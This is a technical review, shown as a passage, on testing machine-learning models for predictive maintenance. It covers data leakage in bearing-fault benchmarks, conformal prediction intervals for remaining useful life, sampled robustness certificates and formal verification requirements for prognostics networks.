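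Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. At one input an hour and a tenth of a second per test, their 10⁻⁹ requirement would take 31.7 years on one computer, or about four months on 100. A network that reads one window an hour is such a system. The obstacle in predictive maintenance is therefore a lack of realistic windows from failing machines, labelled with the correct answer, rather than a lack of computing time. NASA's program could presumably simulate 30,000 engine failures, but even if the network missed none of them, the result would limit the miss rate to 1 in 10,000 only on simulated engines. Applying that figure to real engines assumes that the simulator produces every kind of failure that matters, about as often as it occurs in reality, and with the same traces in the sensor data.

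Accelerated ageing produces real failures sooner. Under the standard life formula for ball bearings, life falls with the cube of the load, so doubling the load cuts it to about an eighth. Testing a network on these failures assumes that a bearing that fails under overload in a week gives the same warning signs as one that wears out over years. A similar assumption failed at Paderborn University, where researchers found that networks they had trained on artificially damaged bearings did poorly on bearings damaged in accelerated life tests. Finding out how well accelerated life tests represent bearings in a factory requires data from factory failures.

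### Data leakage in bearing studies

All of this assumes that the network had not already seen the test cases in some form, but in research on bearing faults it usually had. This is a form of data leakage, a misleading link between the inputs and the correct answers that comes from how researchers collected, processed or divided the data and that will be absent when the network is in use.

Test data can leak into a network's development when, for example, researchers scale the data with an average that includes the test set, or pick the best of several networks by their test scores. Leakage does more damage when it comes from the split between training and test data. If windows from one bearing's recording end up on both sides, the network can learn to recognise the bearing instead of the fault. It then classifies a damaged bearing correctly because that same bearing was labelled as damaged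 in the training data.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, first demonstrated the effect on artificial data for 48 imaginary bearings. Each sample had three numbers that carried noisy information about the fault and 48 that revealed only which bearing it came from. Because of the noise, no method could correctly classify more than 90.3% of samples from new bearings. Simple classifiers exceeded 90.3% on test samples from the bearings they were trained on, which is possible only by recognising the bearings.

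Earlier studies of real data had found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when the test bearings had not been used in training. For example, Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024) compared six common methods on two data sets in *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*. But keeping some bearings back for the test leaves fewer for training, and this alone could make a network worse. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network once and then changing only the test set, so any difference in score had to come from the test set.

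They did this with three public data sets:

- The University of Ottawa data contain 20 bearings, each recorded when healthy, with a weak fault and with a severe one. The network trained on the first 80% of each recording from the training bearings, without the severe faults. One leaky test included those severe faults, and another used the last 20% of the training recordings.
- From the Paderborn data they took 17 bearings, recorded 20 times in each of four operating conditions. The network trained on three conditions. The leaky tests used the same bearings in the fourth condition, further repetitions in the same conditions, or the ends of the training recordings.
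- With the Case Western Reserve University data, each network trained on just three recordings, one for each fault type. One leaky test used the same three bearings under other motor loads, and the other used the ends of the training recordings.

Their metric is the macro AUROC. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random sample with a certain fault than to a random sample without it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking 100%, and "macro" means the average over fault types. These are the scores in per cent when the network received the frequency spectrum of the vibration:

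| Data set | New bearings | Training bearings, different severity or condition | Ends of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 90.2 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Paderborn | 61.3 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| Case Western | 64.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The same network can thus score perfectly or not much better than guessing, depending on the test. The middle column matters most in practice, because many researchers regard a change of load or speed as a demanding test. In the Paderborn data, that change lowered the score by less than 8 points, while new bearings lowered it by almost 39. The effect is smaller in the Ottawa data, partly because only the severe faults in that test came from training bearings. Leakage also hid differences between methods. Preparing the signal as an envelope spectrum raised the score on new Paderborn bearings from 61.3% to 77.0%, but both methods scored 100% on the ends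 of the training recordings.

In a separate set of experiments, Vieira and colleagues tuned their models and evaluated them on new bearings only, averaging over 100 random splits. Here they added a fourth data set, from Hanoi University of Science and Technology, and compared the network with a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees and works from features that engineers choose. The scores are again macro AUROC in per cent:

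| Data set | Bearings | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 20 | 93.1 | 85.6 |
| Paderborn | 17 | 79.6 | 69.8 |
| Case Western | 20 | 74.5 | 85.1 |
| Hanoi | 33 | 76.9 | 80.5 |

The older method did better on two of the four. Vieira and colleagues suspect that leaky tests explain part of neural networks' reputation in this field, since larger models are better at memorising.

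A macro AUROC of 93% is also less useful to a maintenance department than it sounds. With the threshold set to find 90% of faults, the Ottawa network had a false positive rate of 7 to 9% for three fault types and 46% for faults of the cage that holds the balls apart. For outer-ring damage in the Paderborn data, the rate was 60%.

In all four data sets that Vieira and colleagues tested, the network scored clearly higher when it was trained on more bearings. In the Ottawa data, they trained on one, two, three or four of the five bearings for each fault type. The network made more passes through the smaller training sets, so it always processed about the same number of samples, and the higher scores did not come from processing more of them. More recordings of the same bearings are a poor substitute for more bearings. Each Paderborn bearing had 80 recordings, and the network fitted its training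 data almost perfectly but did badly on new bearings.

The original Paderborn study, however, reported 98.3% accuracy and apparently kept training and test bearings apart. Two later studies with strong results apparently did the same. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these figures.

### How common the mistake is

In a review of studies from 2008 to 2020, cited by Vieira and colleagues, 40 of the 41 studies that used the Case Western data had designs open to this bias. Wheat and colleagues found a rigorous split in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024. Vieira and colleagues then checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight had split the data at random, nine had split it by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. None had separated the bearings. All 18 reported results above 94%, and five reported 100%.

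The last sample is small, and only ten of its 18 papers were drawn at random. Even if all 18 had been, by the 3/n reasoning up to 15% of the literature could still be sound, which is consistent with the six in 55. It seems safe to conclude that most published accuracies for bearing faults are too high, but not to say by how much in any one case.

The Case Western data, the most widely used benchmark in the field, include many damaged bearings but only two healthy ones, one at each end of the motor. A fair test requires training the network on one healthy bearing and testing it on the other. If the network raises no false alarm on that single bearing, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of healthy bearings that would trigger one is 1 − 0.05, or 95%.

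### What an honest split leaves open

For a fair test, all the data from one bearing should go into either the training set or the test set. *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* (Matania, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the data by fault size. This also keeps each bearing's data together if each bearing has one fault of one size, but not in the Ottawa data, where the fault in each bearing grows. Factories often do not record which bearing was in which machine, and in that case Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor, or better, by groups of neighbouring sensors, because a sensor also picks up vibration from the bearings next to it. If the network will be used on machines that are not in its training data, some whole machines should be kept out of training for the test.

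Such a split removes a bias that makes the network look better than it is, but it adds no failures. In the main Ottawa experiment, each test set had up to 240 one-second windows from 24 recordings of 8 bearings. If a network classified all 240 correctly, counting each window separately would make its error rate appear to be below 1.2%, but counting only the 8 bearings raises that limit to 31%. Repeating the experiment with 100 random splits makes the average score more stable, although all 100 use the same 20 bearings. Moving bearings from the test set to the training set improves the network but weakens the evidence of how well it performs.

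As with a field trial, the result applies only to similar machines and operating conditions, and all of the Ottawa recordings come from one test rig at one speed and one load. If a plant switches to a different grease, even a flawless test on earlier failures puts an upper bound on the miss rate only for bearings that ran on the old grease. The prediction intervals in the next section depend on a similar assumption, exchangeability.

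## Prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage

A prediction interval gives a range for the remaining life, such as 35 to 85 cycles, instead of a single number. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the range. Neural networks can output such ranges directly, but they are often too narrow. *Probabilistic forecasting of wind turbine remaining useful life using conformalised quantile regression* (Eftekhari Milani, Zappalá and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network for gearbox pumps whose 97.5% intervals contained the true remaining life only about 73% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the width from the network's errors on machines it was not trained on, and a theorem guarantees the coverage.

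### From 99 engines to an interval

Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, describe the simplest version, split conformal prediction. With 99 spare engines and a target of 90%, a strict form of it goes as follows:

1. Hold out 99 engines with run-to-failure records, and train the network on the others.
2. Take one window from each of the 99, at a random moment in the engine's life, and run the network on it.
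3. Compute the absolute difference between the predicted and the true remaining life. This gives 99 errors.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here n is the number of held-out engines and α is the error rate that the plant accepts. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
5. For a new engine, add this error to the network's prediction and subtract it from the prediction to get the two ends of the interval.

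If the 90th smallest error is 25 cycles and the network predicts 60 cycles for a new engine, the interval runs from 35 to 85.

According to the theorem, the interval contains the true remaining life with probability at least 1 − α. The only premise is that the 99 held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution does not depend on their order. Engines drawn independently from the same population meet this condition.

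The coverage guarantee can be proved by ranking the new engine's error together with the other 99. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99, so the true value lies inside the interval.

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the network's layers or weights. Training ends before calibration starts, so the network is a fixed rule that produces one error per engine. A program that predicted 60 cycles for every engine would have the same guarantee, though its intervals would be very wide.

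High targets run into the scarcity of failure records. For 99.9% coverage with 99 engines, k is 99.9 rounded up to 100, and there is no 100th error. The method treats the missing error as infinite, so the interval has no bounds. A bounded interval requires k to be no larger than n:

| Target coverage | Fewest engines for a bounded interval |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

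With 999 engines, the half-width is the largest of the 999 errors. NASA's four subsets together contain only about 700 training engines, and training the network uses some of those.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the sets of engines that the plant might have held out, so the intervals from one particular set can have lower coverage. *PRESCCO* (2026), a statistics paper about medical studies, distinguishes this average from the coverage of the one interval that a researcher has. If the 99 engines are independent, about one held-out set in 20 gives intervals with a true coverage below 85%. With 999 engines and a target of 99.9%, the chance that the true coverage falls short of the target is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. This is why the test in the previous section, which required 95% confidence in one particular system, needed about 3,000 failures for a miss rate of 0.1%.

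### Machines that age, change load or get repaired

An engine's behaviour can change as it ages without violating exchangeability, as long as each engine supplies one window and the engineers choose when to take that window in the same way for the held-out engines and the new one.

The premise fails when many windows come from the same engine, as they commonly do. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier calibrated on all windows from 10% of the training engines and tested on one window per engine. In FD001, about ten engines therefore supplied more than a thousand calibration windows. Eftekhari Milani and colleagues applied conformal prediction to real wind turbine gearbox failures and report intervals 42% shorter on average than those of an existing method. But a referee of their study pointed out that overlapping windows from one turbine are strongly dependent, and asked what counts as one calibration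 observation and what coverage guarantee can be claimed.

Coverage can also fall far below its target if the machine or its sensor readings change after calibration. If a plant runs its pumps at a higher load than before, or a technician fits a different make of bearing, the network's errors may grow while the half-width stays the same. Sensor wear, maintenance events and communication failures can also corrupt readings while the physical process continues as before, according to Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*. In a medical example, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), conformal predictions of kidney disease with a 90% target achieved 80–98% coverage on one set of patients and less than 25% on another.

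Every machine in the calibration set must also have run to failure, so the set has the bias described in the previous section, and a pump under normal maintenance is not exchangeable with the machines in it. The plant cannot easily check how much this affects coverage, because it learns the prediction error for a new pump only if it lets the pump fail.

Javanmardi and Hüllermeier also tested a variant for data that are not exchangeable. It gives each calibration window a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for windows that resemble the new one. In their experiments, the weight fell by 1% for every cycle separating the two windows in time, so a window 100 cycles away had a weight of 0.37. On NASA's engines, the weighted methods had the best average coverage of those they compared.

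The coverage this variant guarantees is lower than 1 − α, by an amount that depends on how much the calibration data still differ from the new case after weighting. A plant would rarely know that amount. Weighting also reduces the effective amount of calibration data. If the weights of 99 engines add up to 49, the infinite error gets 1/(1 + 49), or 2%, of the total weight, so a 99% interval has no bounds. With equal weights of 1, the 99 engines would have been just enough for a bounded interval.

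### Average coverage and coverage near failure

Even with perfectly exchangeable engines, the theorem covers only the average over all windows. Suppose 80% of windows come from early in life and their intervals contain the true value 97.5% of the time. The other 20% come from machines near failure, and their intervals contain it only 60% of the time. The overall coverage is

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%

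The supplier has kept its promise, but the intervals are unreliable in the weeks when the maintenance department has to act.

Part of the problem is that the basic method gives every interval the same width. Conformalized quantile regression instead trains a model to predict a low and a high estimate of the remaining life, and then uses the held-out engines to shift both ends. Robinson (2026), in *Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Aircraft Engines with Risk-Aware Prediction Intervals*, applied it to NASA's simulated engines, with boosted decision trees in place of a neural network and a target of 90%. These are the results, with coverage in per cent:

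| Subset | All test engines | 0–20 cycles left | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 | Mean width in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 92 | 92 | 87 | 90 | 83 | 100 | 47.6 |
| FD002 | 91 | 87 | 77 | 89 | 100 | 94 | 50.7 |
| FD003 | 88 | 100 | 89 | 90 | 91 | 79 | 42.2 |
| FD004 | 92 | 97 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 93 | 58.5 |

Coverage did not fall sharply in the last 20 cycles before failure. This is consistent with Javanmardi and Hüllermeier's finding that their predictions for FD001 became more accurate as failure approached. The lowest figure, 77%, is for FD002 engines with 20 to 40 cycles left, which may be when a planner would order parts. Each figure uses only some of the subset's test engines, so some of the variation is chance. The intervals are also wide, with the average spanning between a third and almost half of the scale, which Robinson capped at 125 cycles of remaining life.

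Results on real bearings were more uneven. Yang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Empirical Calibration and Conditional-Reliability Diagnostics for Bearing RUL Prediction under Operating-Regime Shift*, studied 10 bearings under changing load and speed. Overall, their intervals covered exactly the targeted 90% of cases, but only 66.6% at low load and high speed. A separate correction for each operating regime raised that 66.6% to 94.1%, but they devised the correction after seeing the problem and present it only as a reason to test such corrections properly.

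Wang, Vidal and Pozo (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on Conformal Prediction*, used a transformer on 11 bearings that had run to failure on a test rig. They ran the network 50 times on each window of data with random units switched off, and used the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. Intervals of ±1.96 standard deviations covered 48% of cases, although they would have covered 95% if the errors had been normally distributed with that spread. Conformal calibration widened the intervals to an average of ±6.9 standard deviations and raised coverage to 94.5%, but coverage was only 77.8% and 81.1% for two of the bearings.

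The average width was then 0.74, on a scale that runs from 1 when the system first detects a fault to 0 at failure. For a bearing halfway between detection and failure, a typical interval would run from 0.13 to 0.87, which is of little use to a planner choosing a date. Even this width depends on using many windows from each bearing for calibration. With one window per bearing, a 95% interval would need 19 calibration bearings, but the full data set has 15, which leaves at most 14 to calibrate an interval for the fifteenth.

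Engineers could calibrate separately for each group of cases that matters, but then each group needs enough machines of its own. If 99 engines are spread evenly over six operating conditions and two fault types, each group has about eight engines, and a bounded 90% interval needs at least nine. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) proposes training a second model to estimate where coverage is low, but that model also has to learn from cases with known outcomes.

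When a warning system must give notice a fixed time before failure, the ranking can set the alarm threshold directly. Suppose 99 pumps ran to failure, and the 90th smallest of the network's predictions of remaining life, each made 14 days before a pump failed, is 31 days. If the system opens a work order whenever a prediction is 31 days or less, a new pump that is exchangeable with the 99 has at least a 90% chance of getting one 14 days or more before it fails. This guarantee limits the chance of missing a failure but not the number of false alarms, and a threshold of 31 days will produce more false alarms than one of 14.

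Robinson made a similar trade by allowing fewer dangerous errors, where the engine fails before the interval begins, and more errors where it fails after the interval ends. Across the four subsets, the number of engines with a dangerous error fell from 45 to 22, while the average interval widened by 2% to 10%.

### Certificates from sampled inputs

Random samples can also support claims about robustness. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this for classifiers, the kind of network used to diagnose faults, and tested it on images.

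The method draws a large random sample of inputs. For each input, it records the network's confidence in its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance to the nearest input that would get a different answer, which a separate tool provides. As an example, an input could be called fragile if this distance is below 0.05. If no sampled input with a confidence of 0.9 or more is fragile, then in one of its settings the method would certify that fewer than 0.25% of all inputs are both fragile and at or above that confidence. If at least 5% of all inputs reach a confidence of 0.9, fewer than 5% of those confident inputs are fragile. The procedure yields a false certificate with a probability of at most 1%.

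This setting requires 31,635 sampled inputs, and a stricter one, with a limit of 1% instead of 5%, requires 989,534. About 2,000 would be enough for the first if the engineers fixed the confidence and the distance beforehand, but the larger sample lets them choose both after seeing the results. The required sample size does not depend on the size of the network or its input, because the argument uses only the two recorded numbers. Blohm and colleagues could therefore certify a network with 9.5 million parameters. They put the limit of exact methods for this kind of global robustness at a few hundred parameters.

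Unlike a proof that covers every input in a set, the certificate allows some exceptions and does not identify them. A pump that runs for 20 years spends 0.19% of its life in its last 14 days, so the certificate could be true even if the network were fragile on every window from those days. A random sample of 31,635 windows would include about 60 from those days and would probably expose the weakness, but the 31,635 windows used here come from a few dozen pumps and are not a random sample. The tool also matters, because some tools prove that no closer input gets a different answer, while others only search for one and can miss it.

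On the other hand, the method needs no recorded failures, because robustness does not depend on whether the network's answers are right.

The results on new test images were inconsistent with the certificate in 19 of 230 trials, although a 1% failure rate would produce only two or three such trials on average. Blohm and colleagues had simulated fresh samples by adding random noise to existing images, and they suspect that these samples did not match the test data in most of the 19 cases.

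Networks that predict remaining life output a number, so they need a different form of guarantee from networks that output a class. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* covers both kinds of network. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, estimate a high-probability upper bound on the network's average squared error under random noise. The average can stay below this bound even when the error on one window is large.

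The certificate also depends on how often each input occurs. Blohm and colleagues show that if the sample comes from a different distribution than the inputs in use, the limit on fragile inputs among the confident ones becomes

(ε + Λ) / (p − Λ)

In the first setting, ε is 0.0025 and p, the minimum share of confident inputs, is 0.05. Λ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The limit is 5% when Λ = 0 and 31% when Λ = 0.01. When Λ is above about 0.024, the limit exceeds 100%, so the certificate guarantees nothing. A proof for a set of inputs stays valid when some inputs become more or less common, as long as all inputs stay in the set.

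## Turning maintenance needs into requirements that can be checked

A maintenance department wants warnings early enough to act on, and few unnecessary ones. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, accepts only formulas about the network's inputs and outputs. A guarantee therefore depends first on someone having translated the department's needs into such formulas without losing anything important. No network can meet the most obvious requirement, that its output be close to the true remaining life.

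### Why remaining life has no exact answer

Suppose two pumps have equally worn bearings and send the same window of readings. From tomorrow, one will keep its present load and the other will run at twice that. If the first bearing has 80 days left, and the cube rule for ball bearings holds for the rest of its life, the second has about 10. Because the readings are the same, the network predicts the same remaining life for both. If it predicts 80 days, the system misses the second pump's failure. If it predicts 10 days, the plant replaces the first bearing 70 days early. A prediction of 45 days is wrong by 35 days for both and still triggers no work order for the second pump.

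More training data would not help, because the pumps differ only in their production schedules. Even a requirement that the output be within 30 days of the true remaining life is impossible to meet here, since the output would have to be at least 50 days for one pump and at most 40 days for the other.

Engineers can give the network the planned load as an input. Berri (2021) does something similar for an electromechanical actuator, combining past health measurements and operating conditions with expected future operating conditions. The requirement then concerns remaining life under a plan, and a rush order can change that plan the next day. Some uncertainty remains even when the load is fixed, because two bearings with the same vibration can have cracks of different depths. At best, a network can describe the range of possible lives, for example by giving the number of days that 90% of such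 bearings would survive. Checking that number requires failure records, as with the prediction intervals in the previous section.

Another option is to estimate the machine's present condition. Goglio and colleagues (2025) describe recent work on health indicators as a more interpretable alternative to predicting remaining life directly. Current wear does not depend on next month's orders, and a technician can check the estimate by opening the bearing. But someone still has to convert the estimate into a date before a planner can use it.

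### Labels that follow a convention

Researchers label each training window with the time left, counted back from the failure, but they often change this number, for example by capping it. Robinson caps it at 125 cycles for NASA's engines, and El-Ghoussani and colleagues cap it at 1,000 days. A cap makes sense because an engine with 300 cycles left may not have developed its fault yet, so its readings may look like those of an engine with 200 left. Without a cap, their labels would differ, and the network would have to find a difference that is not in the data.

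But the cap also changes what counts as a correct output. Suppose an engine has 200 cycles left and the network has learned its labels perfectly, so it outputs the cap of 125. Its error is zero against the label but 75 cycles against the true remaining life, so it meets a requirement that the error never exceed 10 cycles only if the engineers chose the label as the reference. The network would also violate a requirement that its estimate fall with every cycle, because its labels stay at 125 for the next 75 cycles.

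Engineers also have to decide what counts as failure. The life of a pump's bearing might end when it seizes or when its vibration passes a limit in the plant's rules. If the bearing could run for three weeks past the limit, the two definitions give remaining-life labels that differ by that much in every window. Either definition can be sensible, but a proof based on one does not carry over to the other.

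### Four kinds of requirement

Most requirements for these networks take one of four forms. In the formulas, f is the network, x is a recorded window and x′ is any other window in the stated set.

Local robustness is the robustness formula from the second section, applied at one recorded window:

‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ ⟹ |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε

Monotonicity means that more wear never raises the estimate. For inputs that rise with wear, it is

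x ≤ x′ ≤ x + δ ⟹ f(x′) ≤ f(x)

An if-then requirement gives a range for the output whenever the inputs are in a certain range. The lower and upper limits are l and u for the inputs and a and b for the output:

l ≤ x′ ≤ u ⟹ a ≤ f(x′) ≤ b

An error bound compares the output with a reference value r, such as the true remaining life at the recorded window:

‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ ⟹ |f(x′) − r| ≤ ε

The first two formulas compare the network's outputs only with each other. The other two need a source of right answers, either an engineer's judgement about the range or a record of when the machine failed.

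A small detail in a formula can change what it requires. Pal and colleagues begin their monotonicity formula with "for every x′ there is a δ". Read literally, this allows a different δ for each x′, small enough that x′ lies outside the range from x to x + δ. Every function then satisfies the formula, including a network whose estimate rises with wear. Pal and colleagues presumably meant a fixed δ, but a verifier checks the formula as written and could correctly prove it for a useless network.

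Monotonicity also depends on the assumption that the readings the network receives rise with wear, which is not always true. A pump vibrates less when it runs more slowly, however worn it is. A damaged bearing can also vibrate less for a while as the rolling balls smooth the edges of a crack. A network that correctly allowed for either effect might violate the formula.

Error bounds come closest to what the maintenance department wants, and they work well where the right answer is known for every input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes such requirements for networks that predict where a database has stored a record. A program can look up the true position of any record, so the requirement can cover whole ranges of inputs. For remaining life, however, the right answer is known only for windows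 from machines that ran to failure.

Pal and colleagues checked a requirement of this kind on a simulated engine from NASA's FD001 subset. They added noise to 100 consecutive windows and required every possible output to stay within 10 cycles of the actual remaining life. Only 13 windows passed at the lowest noise level. When the noise affected a single reading, or all sensors at the last time step, the number was still 13 at the highest level. When it affected one sensor throughout the window, the number fell to 8 as the noise increased. Noise was therefore not the main problem, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network did not follow the actual remaining life well. They report these figures as robustness, but the allowed range is centred on the true value, so a prediction that is off by more than 10 cycles fails even without noise.

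### A network that always answers 50

A program that ignores its input and always outputs 50 cycles meets the robustness requirement for any δ and ε, because its output never changes. It also meets the monotonicity requirement, which only rules out a rising estimate. Requiring the estimate to fall strictly would exclude this program, but it would also exclude a good network whose estimate stays at the cap while the engine is healthy.

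A program that always predicts 50 cycles can even do fairly well on error bounds. Between 60 and 40 cycles before an engine fails, its answer is within 10 cycles of the truth for 21 windows in a row. If the 100 windows from Pal and colleagues included that stretch, the program would have passed more of them than the trained network did.

Two if-then requirements are enough to exclude it. One could require an estimate below 14 cycles when vibration is very strong, and the other an estimate above 60 when all readings are normal. The engineers then have to decide where "normal" ends and "very strong" begins. A wider gap between the two makes the requirements easier to meet, but the network may output anything inside that gap.

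### Noise tolerance and early detection

A more serious difficulty arises when a fault first appears as a change no larger than the noise. Suppose an early bearing fault raises every vibration reading in the window by 2%, and the engineers require robustness to noise of up to 2.5% in each reading, with ε = 10 days. The window from the faulty pump is then a noisy version of the healthy window, so the network's estimates for the two must differ by less than 10 days. If the healthy bearing has 120 days left and the faulty one has 30, the right answers are 90 days apart. At least one estimate must then be wrong by more than 40 days, however the network is designed or trained.

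If the requirement applies at every possible window, not just recorded ones, it also limits the effect of larger changes. Any rise in vibration of less than 25% can be divided into ten steps of less than 2.5% of the healthy level, and each step lowers the estimate by less than 10 days. If the healthy estimate is 120 days, the estimate stays above 20 days throughout such a rise, so a system with a 14-day threshold cannot open a work order until vibration has risen by at least 25%.

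However, noise and faults differ over time. Random errors in 30 readings mostly cancel out when the network averages them, while a fault shifts all 30 in the same direction. But the requirement covers every combination of errors up to 2.5%, including the one in which all 30 readings are too high. The fault produces that combination, but random noise is extremely unlikely to do so.

Engineers can avoid most of the conflict by describing the noise more precisely. They might allow an error in only one reading at a time, as Pal and colleagues did in their simplest test, or put a tight limit on the average error over the window. A limit on the average is a linear constraint involving many inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the standard file format for requirements could not express such constraints until version 2.0 came out in 2026.

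The narrower requirement leaves out some real disturbances. If a sensor drifts and all its readings rise by 2%, the change looks the same as the early bearing fault. Unless data from another sensor can distinguish the two, the network must either give a false alarm when the sensor drifts or miss the fault.

Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) propose detecting faults on board satellites so that operators learn of them earlier. They used a verifier to measure how much a network's input can change before its output becomes unstable. A larger margin lets the network tolerate more noise, but if the margin exceeds the change that the smallest important fault causes, the network will miss that fault.

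### The ForMuLA project

Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked on checkable requirements in the ForMuLA project, whose report appeared in 2023. They used a deep convolutional network to estimate bearing life.

The project started from objectives that EASA had drafted in words for certifying machine learning, among them that a trained model should be stable, robust and behave as intended. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how to turn such wishes into formulas for a bearing-life network:

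- The wish that small disturbances should not change the estimate much became a stability requirement, which is local robustness in the terms used here. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins, uses "robustness" for something else, namely how the network responds near the limits of the conditions it was designed for.
- The wish that a deteriorating bearing should not get a longer estimate became a monotonicity requirement. It refers to condition indicators, which are figures calculated from the readings to track damage. In one case, though, Kirov and colleagues use "monotonicity" for the sequence of an indicator's values within the window, and not for how the estimate responds to it.

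Collins included a third kind of requirement, the if-then range, when it offered networks of this type as a benchmark for verification competitions. The benchmark's robustness requirements cover changes of 5% to 40% in between 2 and 16 input numbers. These are large changes to a few numbers, so requiring robustness to them does not necessarily conflict with detecting a small change across the whole window.

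In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) call stability and monotonicity "non-functional" requirements. Engineers use that term for constraints on how a system does its job, which here is to estimate the bearing's remaining life. Neither requirement refers to how long a bearing actually lasted.

Kirov and colleagues wanted these properties to hold globally, but a global monotonicity requirement compares every possible window with every other window that shows more wear. They reduced it to a set of local requirements, one around each point in the test data. For example, if the network outputs 45 days for a recorded window, it must not output more than 45 for any window with slightly more wear. This problem is much simpler because only one window is unknown and linear constraints can describe the whole requirement. The standard file format at the time was also limited to local requirements,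 because it could not express a comparison between two runs of one network.

They then combined abstract interpretation with simulation-based falsification. Abstract interpretation computes limits that the output cannot exceed, and the requirement is proved if those limits meet it. Falsification runs the network on many inputs from the set to look for a counterexample. If the limits are too loose and the simulation finds no counterexample, the requirement remains undecided.

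Kirov and colleagues concluded from their numerical results that the approach works for this network, but each proof is local and covers only the neighbourhood of one test window. Suppose the verifier proves monotonicity for vibration levels within 0.2 of two recorded values, 1.0 and 2.0. The estimate could still rise by 40 days as vibration goes from 1.3 to 1.7. Kirov and colleagues left two tasks to future work: collecting evidence that the reduction is feasible, and calculating how far the local results can differ from the global one. Neither is needed for a refutation, because one local counterexample also disproves the global requirement.

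After 2023, most follow-up work moved to other systems. EASA used ForMuLA as input to MLEAP, a two-year research project on approving machine learning in aviation, and published the *MLEAP Final Report* in 2024. According to EASA, the project's test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection of aircraft, so none predicted remaining life. The Collins benchmark is still in use, but its requirements in the 2026 competition have the same types and ranges as those in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022).

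Collins has also worked on something closer to an error bound. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a formal method for bounding a network's error on inputs it did not see in training, a problem for which engineers usually rely on statistics. Any such bound needs an assumption about how quickly the right answer can change between recorded cases. For two pumps with identical readings but different future loads, the right answers differ by 70 days, so no limit on that rate of change can hold.

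### Which faults partial requirements rule out

A set of requirements can be useful without capturing everything that maintenance needs. Each of the four kinds excludes a particular fault in the network:

- Local robustness rules out a network that changes a healthy machine's estimate from 100 days to 5 because of one slightly wrong reading.
- Monotonicity rules out a network that has learned a relationship backwards. If a plant always replaces bearings that vibrate strongly, its records may show strong vibration followed by long service. A network trained on them could learn that strong vibration means a long life.
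- An if-then requirement can rule out a network that is less sensitive than the alarm it replaces. If the old system raised an alarm at a certain vibration level, the engineers can require an estimate below 14 days at that level and above. Output limits also exclude absurd answers, such as a remaining life of −150 days.
- An error bound rules out large errors near recorded failures, so it excludes a network that does well on the recorded windows but fails on slightly different ones.

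Verifiers find such faults in practice. Cofer describes a study of a Boeing neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions. The verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

Engineers can also design a model so that it meets a requirement automatically. MathWorks' *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning* describes a network whose estimate of an engine's remaining life can only fall. It did better than an ordinary convolutional network on the one test engine shown, which is little evidence of better accuracy in general. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) uses a much simpler model that computes damage as a running total, which makes the estimate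 monotonic. But a total that can only grow cannot correct an overestimate, and someone has to reset it after a repair. The paper did not run a verifier, and it acknowledges that its end-of-life requirement depends on the estimated damage, so it does not cover a failure that the model does not register.

The toy network, whose output is 90 − 30h₁ + 10h₂ days, met the if-then requirement for strong vibration but still gave the overheated bearing another 60 days. A second requirement, monotonicity in temperature, would have exposed a fault. At a scaled vibration of 0, the estimate wrongly rises from 90 days to 100 when the scaled temperature rises from 0 to 1.

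Suppose the engineers remove the term 10h₂, which caused the problem. The output is now 90 − 30h₁, which never rises with vibration or temperature and still meets the vibration requirement. But the estimate for the overheated bearing only falls to 30 days, so no work order opens. Requiring the estimate to be below 14 days whenever the temperature is very high would expose this too, but someone has to think of that requirement.

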